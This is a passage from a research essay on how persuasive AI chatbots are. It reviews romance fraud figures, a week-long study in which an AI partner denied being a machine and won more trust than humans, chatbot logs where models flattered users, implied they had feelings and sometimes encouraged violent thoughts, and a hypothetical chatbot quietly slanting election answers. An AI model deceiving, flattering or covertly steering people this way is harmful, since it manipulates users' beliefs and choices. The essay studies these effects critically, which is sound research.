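| Share of people who became victims | 1% | 0.001% |
| People contacted for each victim | 100 | 100,000 |

Police reports would look the same whether the fraudsters contacted 100,000 people or 100 million, so the reports can't show how persuasive the messages were. If they contacted 100,000, they persuaded one stranger in 100 to hand over money, a far higher rate than in the campaign experiments, where late contact won about one vote per 800 people. If they contacted 100 million, they persuaded almost nobody, and found a few susceptible people only because they wrote to so many.

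We cannot infer the success rate from the profits either, because fraud could make money even at a very low rate. The average loss per complaint to the FBI is about $40,000, so 1,000 victims would lose about $40 million. That is $400 for each person contacted if the gangs contacted 100,000 people, and 40 cents if they contacted 100 million. An automated first message probably costs far less than 40 cents, and the gangs pay for long conversations only with people who reply.

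Fraudsters also stop writing to people who seem poor or doubtful, according to Gressel and colleagues. A success rate among people who receive weeks of messages would therefore apply only to a filtered group, like the Unification Church's workshop guests.

Experimenters count everyone who takes part, which avoids the problem of studying only people whose beliefs shifted. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants reported their belief after every message from an AI. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then drifted partly back.

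### A week of messages from a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust over a week as well as a person could. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and used four of them in a pilot. Of the 32 who began the main study, ten withdrew, leaving 22. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days.

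The researchers did not tell participants that one partner was an AI. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and had instructions to deny being a machine. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. All conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (about four) for the human.

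Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% intervals, calculated from these counts, run from about 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human partners. Every participant met both partners, so the proper test compares the number who installed only the AI's app with the number who installed only the human's. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The evidence on trust is firmer. Participants rated the AI higher on a combined trust score (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

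The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which some participants may have found more useful. The human partners were not fraudsters, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real fraudsters, with months of practice and a gang threatening them, would do better.

Even a large, perfectly matched experiment of this kind would leave out the stage at which most fraud targets probably drop out. These participants had promised to chat every day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. If we count the ten who withdrew as refusals, compliance falls to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. Installing a free app also requires almost no sacrifice, and Gressel and colleagues say their rates do not predict financial losses.

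The deception mostly held during the week. Some participants suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also shows that the two partners wrote noticeably differently, so some participants may have been partly aware of the deception at the time.

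The partners here had no case to argue, so information probably wasn't what won people over, unlike in the British debates. Participants praised the AI as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". A model can give thousands of people that kind of attention at once, all day, and a 15-minute experiment hardly measures what it can achieve.

### Delusions during long chatbot use

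Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Journalists have described people who became deluded while using chatbots heavily, and often call this "AI psychosis". In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. Clinicians have published a detailed study of one patient, and a review of psychiatrists' case notes found 38 patients who may have been harmed by using a chatbot.

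*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the conversations themselves. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and on a checked sample its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study can describe delusional conversations but can't measure how common they are.

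All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in more than a third. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Another tried to found a church. A third user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. This user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

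Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot sometimes encouraged them. The paper says this happened in 17% of cases in one place and 33% in another. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Affection may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have been more likely both to express affection and to continue.

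In one respect, these logs are a purer case of communication alone than romance fraud, because the chatbot had no money to offer and no accomplices. But as far as anyone knows, nobody had instructed the chatbot to spread these beliefs. It often adopted what users said and built on it, whereas a fraudster has to lead the victim to one particular act.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* overlooks this difference when it cites such cases as clear evidence that people are "hackable by existing AIs". It acknowledges that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect healthier people too. This prediction would follow if the delusions came from the model's skill. If they came mainly from its tendency to agree, a more capable model that contradicted its users more often would do less harm.

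### Did the chatbot cause the belief?

A delusion that appears during long chatbot use has three possible explanations. The chatbot may have created the belief in someone who was well. It may have strengthened a belief that was already forming. Or the person may have been falling ill anyway and used the chatbot more as a result. Psychiatrists have long seen the last pattern with other technologies. Radio and television shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and a 1919 paper describes the delusion of an "influencing machine" with invisible wires.

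*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbots only echoed their users. It compared two statistical models. In the first, a user's delusional messages could affect the chatbot's later messages, but not the reverse. The second allowed influence in both directions and fitted the logs much better.

In the second model, the influence of one delusional message after $t$ further turns by the party it influences is

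$$\beta e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\beta$ is its initial strength and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. For users influencing chatbots, $\beta$ was 5.68 and $\lambda$ was 1.51. For chatbots influencing users, the values were 1.25 and 0.86. The chatbot's influence therefore starts out much weaker but becomes the larger of the two after about two turns. Mehta and colleagues call it longer-lasting, though after three turns only 8% of it remains. The strongest influence over a whole conversation was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

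This pattern fits the second explanation best, with users making the sharp leaps and chatbots sustaining the idea. But the researchers acknowledge that the order of messages cannot prove cause. Whenever a conversation returns to a user's theory, both sides will write delusional messages for a while, so each side's messages will help predict the other's. The labelling may add to the problem, because the AI that labelled each message also read the three before it, and a wild claim from the chatbot could make an ambiguous reply from the user look delusional. Human raters disagreed with about a third of the AI's decisions to label a user message delusional.

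The logs contain no diagnoses and no record of the person's health before the first message, so they cannot rule out the third explanation. An experiment could, but exposing people to a chatbot that might make them deluded would be unethical. The conspiracy experiments make it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief, but a higher belief rating on a slider is very far from a delusion that takes over someone's life.

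### How many cases would have happened anyway?

To estimate how often romance fraudsters' messages persuade people, we would need to know little more than how many people they contacted, because hardly anyone would send them savings without those messages. Delusions also occur without chatbots, so to estimate a chatbot's influence we need to know both how many people use it and how many similar people become deluded without one.

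Suppose again that there are 1,000 known cases, this time of delusion among chatbot users, and assume for illustration that 5 in 100,000 people would have become deluded over the same period anyway. If there were 100,000 users, 1,000 cases would be overwhelming evidence that chatbots harm people or attract people who are already ill, because we would expect only 5. Among 100 million users we would expect 5,000, so the 1,000 known cases could all be coincidence. The real number of users is much closer to 100 million. In a survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship, which is roughly 40 million people in the US alone.

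However, a large number of users does not show that chatbots are harmless. If chatbots raised the number of people with delusions from 5,000 to 6,000, they would have caused 1,000 cases, and nobody reading the news reports could tell those cases from the rest.

OpenAI has estimated what share of its users show signs of mental health problems, such as suicidal intentions, but that share includes everyone with such signs, whatever the cause. Moore and colleagues also advise caution about any proportion that depends on an AI reading the messages, including their own. The 38 patients in the case notes can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many other patients used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm.

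Even exact rates would not show the upper limit of text-only influence, because they would come from fraudsters who gave up on difficult targets and chatbots that had no particular belief to promote. A persistent persuader with a definite aim might do better or worse. The cases do show that a few people can change in extreme ways during weeks of text conversation.

Chatbot developers hold much of the missing data, and Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. A developer could also release a less flattering model to a random half of its users first and compare the number of new cases in the two halves. It would then have a control group and know how many users the cases came from, without exposing anyone to more risk than they already faced.

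## What the measurements miss

The fraud and chatbot cases are the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many people dealt with the same fraudsters or chatbots and came to no harm. Randomized experiments count everyone who takes part, but some of their other problems make persuasion look stronger than it would be outside a survey, and others make it look weaker.

### The cases side by side

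In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. The table compares their results with those of the earlier cases. A point is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100, and a figure "per 100" is the number of people out of every 100.

| Case | Medium and length of contact | People reached | Outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect |
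|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late contact in US general elections | Mail, calls, visits or advertisements, seconds to minutes | Voters | Vote | 0.13 per 100 | No later measurement |
| Deep canvassing in Miami | Doorstep, 10 minutes | Voters who answered the door | Warmth towards transgender people | About 10 points | Still present at three months |
| Hitler's speeches | Rally, usually one extra visit | Everyone living near the venue | Nazi vote | About 0 for parliament, 1.2 per 100 in April 1932 | Unclear |
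| Father Coughlin | Radio, weekly for years | Counties with good reception | Roosevelt's vote | Unknown | −2 per 100 for each standard deviation of exposure |
| Unification Church | Residential workshop, a weekend or longer | Guests who had agreed to attend | Full-time membership | About 10 per 100 | Fewer than 4 per 100 after two years |
| AI on conspiracy theories | Text, 8 minutes | Paid participants who believed a theory | Belief | −16.8 points | No measurable fading at two months |
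| AI on candidates | Text, three to five rounds | Supporters of the other side | Support for a candidate | 4 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third left after a month |
| GPT-4o on British policies | Text, 9 minutes | Paid participants | Agreement | About 9 points | 36% to 42% left after a month |
| AI against human experts | Text, 14 minutes | Paid participants | Agreement | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after five to ten months |
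| AI on petitions | Text, 7 minutes | Paid participants | Signature | 12.8 and 19.7 per 100 in two experiments | No later measurement |
| AI on charity | Text, 10 minutes | Paid participants | Gift from a £1 bonus | 21 pence | No detectable effect after 4.5 months |
| Romance fraud | Messages, weeks or months | An unknown number of strangers | Money lost | Rate unknown | Rate unknown |
| Chatbot-linked delusions | Text, often weeks | An unknown number of heavy users | Delusional belief | Rate unknown | Rate unknown |

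Votes, signatures and memberships are counts of people, but belief and agreement are measured as averages on a slider, which cannot be converted into a number of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper on champion debaters, reports both kinds of figure. The AI moved average agreement by about 13 points, and 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

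Even a single experiment can produce numbers that look unrelated. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. The chatbot's effect on an index of three questions was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9% of the scale's range. Support for the tuition policy, one of those three questions, rose by about 13 percentage points.

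The rows for Hitler and Coughlin measure effects on places rather than on individual listeners, so the effect on each listener could be far larger. Moving into a commune is a much bigger commitment than signing a petition, so the same percentage in both rows would not mean equal persuasion. The AI conversations about beliefs and policies come closest to a common scale, since they all used ratings from 0 to 100 and were about the same length. They still differ in how much people already knew about the subject and where on the scale they started.

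### Scales with an end

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who already agree have little room to move up. Suppose a persuader could move anyone by 30 points if the scale had room, and half the audience starts at 40 and the other half at 90. The first half gains 30 points and the second half gains 10, so the average effect is 20. A weaker persuader who could move anyone by 10 points would have an average effect of 10, so the stronger one would look only twice as strong despite being three times as strong.

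Bounded scales therefore lower estimates, especially for the strongest persuaders. As Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, this may partly explain why AI's lead over human experts was much smaller among participants who already agreed with the position.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing people whose views can still shift substantially, but then the average no longer describes the public. The conspiracy experiments kept only participants who rated their theory at least 50. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Either choice usually produces a larger effect than the same conversation would have on a random sample.

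### Answers to please the researchers

In most AI persuasion experiments, participants rate a policy, talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again. Almost anyone could tell that the study is testing whether the chatbot changes their rating. Some participants may raise their rating to be polite or because they think the researchers want them to. This demand effect would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

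Researchers can test for this by telling some participants what result they expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets, to see whether they preferred outlets friendly to their own party. Mummolo and Peterson gave this information about the purpose in three ways:

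- In the first of five surveys, they gave one group a hint, told another group the hypothesis outright and told a third group nothing.
- In the second, they told one group to expect a certain result and another group to expect the opposite.
- In the other three, they told people the hypothesis and offered some of them an extra 25 cents for answering in line with it.

They then calculated how much the information changed the result of the experiment:

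$$D = (T_{\text{told}} - C_{\text{told}}) - (T_{\text{not told}} - C_{\text{not told}})$$

$T$ and $C$ are the average answers in the treatment and control groups. If a message shifts answers by 8 points among people who don't know the hypothesis and by 11 points among people who do, $D$ is 3, and a demand effect is the likely cause of the difference.

Knowing the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. In the one borderline result, people who knew the hypothesis were less likely to confirm it, and this did not recur in a second survey. The bonus changed some results but made no detectable difference on average.

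Inattention may explain part of this. Only a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list without being told it. In the first survey, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points, so many still did not know the study's purpose minutes after reading it. Participants who have just argued with a chatbot for 14 minutes are much more likely to know the purpose, so a null result among distracted survey-takers may not apply to them.

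Other studies also suggest that demand effects are modest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks, and estimated bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28, that is 3.6 points. An error of that size would be a minor part of AI's 13-point effect on opinions about British policies, but nearly all of the 4-point effect on American voters. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

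Evidence from chatbots also counts against a large demand effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. If participants had been eager to go along with an obvious attempt at persuasion, making it more obvious should have had the opposite effect. However, some people may resist a chatbot's attempt to persuade them while still wanting to help confirm a researcher's hypothesis.

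Effects that last for months are also hard to explain as politeness. Someone who moved a slider to please a researcher has little reason to do it again ten months later, and may not remember which side the chatbot took. But this shows only that the lasting part of the effect was real. When an effect shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9, some of the lost 11 points may have been politeness rather than a belief that faded. In the conspiracy experiments, nearly the whole effect remained after two months, so politeness can explain much less of it.

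### Paid attention, short sessions and missing opponents

Paid participants read messages they might otherwise skip. Chen, Kalla and colleagues told participants to watch a campaign video carefully and gave them no way to skip it. They then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the effect would be if the video ran as an advertisement on YouTube. The median answer was 14% of the effect in the survey, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses by people who know the evidence from both surveys and real advertising, and most expected the survey to exaggerate the effect several times over.

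The discount for a chatbot could be smaller, because someone who has chosen to talk to one is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But people who join survey panels may be unusual too. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had come to the chatbot through a Meta advertisement. The debater experiments had the same weakness, since many participants signed up for several sessions. AI's lead over humans held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in all 49 had volunteered.

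If trust builds over time, experiments that use a short conversation with a stranger underestimate how persuasive text can be. Romance fraudsters write for weeks before asking for money, presumably because asking on the first day would fail. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them.

However, more contact does not always make people easier to persuade. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those with a favourable view of scientific authority found the messages easier to read over time and became more supportive of measures against climate change. Those with an unfavourable view found them harder and more tiring to read, and became less supportive. Contact also worked against Claude when quiz takers learned to distrust it.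 Measuring a single session probably underestimates the influence of a persuader whom people like and trust, and overestimates that of one who annoys them or gets caught lying.

Laboratory experiments also leave out opposing arguments. A participant hears one side and then gives her opinion. During an election she would also hear from a rival campaign, her family and perhaps a rival chatbot. If two chatbots each move people by 10 points in opposite directions and everyone talks to both, the average change is about zero, although an experiment on either one alone would measure a 10-point effect.

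*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief, general warning helped protect participants who saw it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Experiments without opponents or warnings therefore overestimate what a persuader could achieve in an open contest, but not what he could achieve with someone who hears only him, as was nearly the case for German radio listeners after January 1933.

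### What people say and what they do

Most of the AI experiments measured opinions because ratings are easy to collect. The petition study tested whether those ratings predict what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After the conversation, participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization. Only those who finished every step counted as having signed.

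A study that measured only opinions would have missed most of the chatbot's effect. In the first experiment, the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points and the amount donated to the organization by 8 pence. In the second, they raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations, or about 4 points on the support scale if the standard deviation is 28.

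The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested five models in three kinds of conversation, for 15 versions in all. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment was 0.18.

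These correlations are very imprecise because there were so few versions. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong relation is still possible. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any relation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare chatbot versions, they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

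Better evidence comes from comparing what changed opinions with what produced signatures. In the first experiment, versions that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not produce more signatures (−0.15). In the second, the instruction to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

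| Strategy in the second experiment | Extra signatures per 100 people |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan how they will act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who already did, perhaps because supporters need only a reminder and a link. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings were already too close to the top of the scale to rise much, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

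Attitude measures understate how much a message changes behaviour when people already agree and only need prompting, and they could greatly overstate it when the act is demanding. Signing a petition takes a minute, and donating from a £1 bonus costs at most £1. Nobody has measured how much a chatbot that moves opinions by 13 points would change a vote, a large gift or a medical decision.

### Why the top result is usually too high

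Luck inflates the largest effect on record, as in the earlier example of twenty leaflets that all had the same true effect. Suppose now that the leaflets differ, with true effects that average 5 points and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each test still has a standard error of 2 points, so the test results vary more than the leaflets do. The best of the 20 results will be about 9.2 points on average. Only a fifth of the variation in the results comes from real differences between leaflets, because 1² is a fifth of 1² + 2². The best available guess about the winning leaflet's true effect is therefore

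$$5 + \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} \times (9.2 - 5) \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

The winning leaflet is probably only slightly better than average, but the headline figure is more than half as large again as the truth.

Selective publication can do the same to an average. Suppose many teams test a message with a true effect of 2 points, again with a standard error of 2. A result must exceed about 3.9 points to count as statistically significant. About one team in six will get such a result by luck, and those results will average about 5 points. If journals publish only those, the published average will be two and a half times the true effect.

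The remedy is to measure the winner again with new people, or to correct for luck in the analysis. In the first two debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, which gave 318 estimates because 43 debaters took part twice. Three were significantly higher than the AI's average, but about 16 such results would arise by chance if every human were exactly as good as the AI. After a correction for luck like the one above, the best human result was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

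Researchers can also inflate the top result through their choice of issues. The debaters voted for the ten issues on which they expected to be most persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially effective, which makes sense for testing whether a disclosure weakens persuasion. But the effect on such issues is not a reliable estimate of the effect on ordinary ones.

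### From one conversation to a whole population

A persuader's total influence depends on how many people hear him as well as on how well he speaks. If $N$ people see an invitation to talk, a share $s$ take part in the conversation, it changes the views of a share $e$ of those, and a share $d$ of the changes last, the number of people persuaded is

$$P = N \times s \times e \times d$$

Chen and colleagues measured something close to each of these. Their Meta advertisement offering $1 for talking to a chatbot reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, a chatbot conversation immediately raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The table applies these rates to a million people.

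| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | | 1,000,000 |
| Write at least two messages | 0.88% | 8,800 |
| Support the policy because of the conversation | 13% | 1,150 |
| Still support it five weeks later | 38% | 440 |

More than 99% of the people who saw the advertisement never talked to the AI. An AI twice as persuasive would win over 880 people instead of 440, while the same AI would win over about 5,000 if one person in ten accepted the invitation to talk. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

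The estimate that chatbot persuasion costs less than campaign advertising comes from the same study. Its $48 to $74 per persuaded voter covers three ways of finding people to talk to. (The journal version gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.)

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per voter persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
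| Advertisement on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Advertisement on Meta without payment | $3.68 | $74 |

These figures assume that 5% of conversations win a lasting supporter, as in the survey experiment. The $100 figure for a video advertisement rests on a much harsher assumption. Chen and colleagues counted only 1% of the video's survey effect, the lowest answer any of their 12 experts gave, but all of the chatbot's. They acknowledge that the 1% is conservative and that counting the chatbot's full effect may overstate what it can do.

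The result depends almost entirely on that choice. With the experts' median of 14%, the video would win 0.7 voters per 100 viewers and, at $50 per 1,000 viewings, cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per voter. The claim that chatbots are cheaper than advertising is therefore much weaker than the published ranges suggest.

Better models would lower the chatbot's cost, but not enough to reverse this. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. If that advantage of about 50% lasted, the chatbot's cost per voter would fall by about a third.

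A campaign also has to reach enough people. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high because their advertisement came from a university, which people tend to trust more.

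Low rates of exposure protect the public mainly from outsiders who have to pay for an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot may already have one, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Suppose 5 million people ask one chatbot about an election, and its answers quietly favour one side. If those answers led 5% of them to change their vote, as in the survey experiment, that would be 250,000 votes at almost no extra cost. The real rate would probably be lower, since a slanted answer is not the same as an open attempt to persuade.

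### Experiments that nobody may run

The table of cases includes the outcomes that worry people most only where they happened outside research studies. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the debater experiments, and every participant gave informed consent. No such committee would approve a test in which an AI tried as hard as it could to make people injure themselves or hand over their savings, and the test would be informative only if some of them did.

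Instead of harmful acts, researchers test harmless ones, such as installing a free app or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest vaccination and dieting as harder tests for future work. These would show whether AI's effect shrinks as the act becomes more demanding, but a person might still be glad to have done either. Someone about to hurt herself may resist the act in ways that nobody resists signing a petition.

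Consent also changes what researchers can measure. A participant knows she is in a study, can leave at any time and usually learns the truth at the end, whereas a fraud victim has none of these protections. An ethics committee would probably want researchers to exclude people in a mental health crisis, who may be the most susceptible. If researchers asked a commercial chatbot to push people towards a dangerous act, it might refuse, and the study would then measure its safeguards instead of its persuasive power. The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because the chatbots always agreed to argue about wages and tuition.

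This gap could bias the evidence in either direction. Experiments on low-stakes acts probably overstate how easily ten minutes of conversation could get an ordinary person to do something dangerous. They provide almost no evidence of what a persuader could achieve with months to work, no rules and a free choice of victims.

Even if researchers had permission to run a large experiment, it could miss a rare act. If 7,000 people talked to a persuasive AI and none of them did anything dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300, at 95% confidence.

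## Can a maximum be inferred from the effects observed?

The largest effect observed so far is only a lower bound on how persuadable people are, because experiments can't rule out a more persuasive message. Any estimate of the maximum therefore depends on an untested assumption about persuaders or messages. Believers in superpersuasion and sceptics make different assumptions, and they often have different abilities in mind.

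### Levels of persuasive ability

One blogger sorts persuasive ability into five levels and splits the fourth in two. The last column of the table gives the closest evidence from the cases in earlier sections.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Explain a well-supported idea, but persuade less well than a good salesman | IBM's early debating system |
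| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local dealership | AI beat laypeople and canvassers in short typed conversations |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give some people entirely new goals and win their devotion | Famous leaders and the Unification Church, though words were only part of the cause |
| 4a. Charismatic leader, multiplied | Do this to huge numbers of people, with a different appeal to each | None |
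| 4b. Hypnotic | Make people do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | None |
| 5. Complete control | Trigger any act a person's body can perform | None |

The blogger would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible. Scott Alexander, who believes in superpersuasion, suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that it might be "another step (or two, or three)" along the line from a popular schoolmate to a very good salesman to Steve Jobs. He doesn't predict hypnosis either, so a sceptic who rejects level 5 may not disagree with him. The dispute is mostly about levels 3 and 4a.

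### Records and bell curves

In his exchange with Nostalgebraist about Hubbard and Hitler, Alexander imagined Socrates concluding that nothing could be colder than about 40°F, because Athens rarely gets colder than that. Physicists later found that the lowest possible temperature is about 500 degrees lower, and justified that figure with experiments and a theory. Alexander wants a similar justification from anyone who claims that no one could be more persuasive than the best persuader so far.

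The strongest effect on record can't by itself show whether the limit is low or high, because the gap between record and limit varies from one activity to another. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays as well as anyone ever will, whereas in chess, computers easily beat every human champion. Some sceptics think the limit on persuasion is fairly low. They argue that people reach extraordinary skill mainly in activities with fixed rules, clear scores and little luck, while persuaders deal with unpredictable people who may be trying to resist them.

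Skill is still useful even when luck makes it harder to see. A casino can lose any single bet and still profit over a year from a small advantage. An AI system that talks to millions of people could benefit from a small advantage in persuasion in the same way, and could learn from far more conversations than any salesman has in a lifetime.

Alexander also argues from the distribution of human talent. Usain Bolt, he says, was the fastest of billions of people whose running ability follows a bell curve. If a law of nature stopped anyone from running faster than 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would tie at that speed. Bolt stood out instead, which suggests that his speed depended on how many people there are, and that the physical limit is far higher. Alexander places Bill Clinton about six standard deviations above the average in charisma, and thinks it would be a crazy coincidence if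 the limit on charisma were exactly there.

Nobody has measured Clinton's charisma, however, and people's impression of it comes partly from his having been president. The comparison also leaves out the listener. A runner's speed depends mainly on his own body, but a persuader succeeds only if someone else changes her mind, and she may have reasons to refuse that charm can't remove. Also, not every limit would cause obvious bunching. If extra skill brings diminishing gains, the best persuaders could still stand out slightly even when all of them were close to the maximum.

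The 2026 trials of AI against human experts allow a better test, because Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much individual persuaders differed. The best estimate of the true spread among the 56 elite debaters was zero, which would mean they were all equally persuasive. By Alexander's reasoning, this suggests a limit near their average of 8.3 points. But AI moved similar listeners by 13.9 points, so any limit applied to the debaters rather than the listeners. The debaters may have been limited by how much a person can type in 14 minutes, since an AI held to human length and speed only tied with coached debaters.

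### The best of a million persuaders

The bell curve can also give a rough estimate of how persuasive the best human might be. If persuaders' true effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect of the best of $n$ persuaders is

$$\text{best of } n = \mu + m_n \tau$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average effect, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true effects between persuaders, and $m_n$ is how many standard deviations above the average we should expect the best of $n$ people to be. $m_n$ is about 3.24 for a thousand people, 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion.

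Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the estimate of zero for the debaters with 0.7 points, a figure pooled across all the groups of human persuaders. With that figure, the expected best of a million such debaters is 8.3 + 4.86 × 0.7, or about 11.7 points, below AI's 13.9.

The selected laypeople, who had won places through a tournament, give a very different answer. Their average effect was 7.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues put the chance that a new persuader from this group would beat AI at 0.09%. On a normal curve, 0.09% of people are more than 3.12 standard deviations above the average, so the spread they used must have been about

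$$\tau = \frac{13.9 - 7.2}{3.12} \approx 2.15 \text{ points}$$

The expected best of a million is then 7.2 + 4.86 × 2.15, or about 17.6 points, well above AI. The table also shows the result if the two groups exchange spreads.

| Group | Average effect | Assumed spread | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
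| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 2.15 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 21.4 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 2.15 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 20.3 |

The result depends far more on the assumed spread than on the choice of group. If people had the same average as the debaters and a spread of 1.15 points, the best of a million would match AI. If the spread were slightly larger, humans better than AI would probably exist, but if it were slightly smaller, we couldn't hope to find one.

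The trials were too small to show which is true. Each debater held only about 18 conversations. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of an illustrative 20 points, the standard error of a debater's average is nearly 5 points. The researchers could therefore easily have estimated zero difference between debaters even if real differences of one or two points existed.

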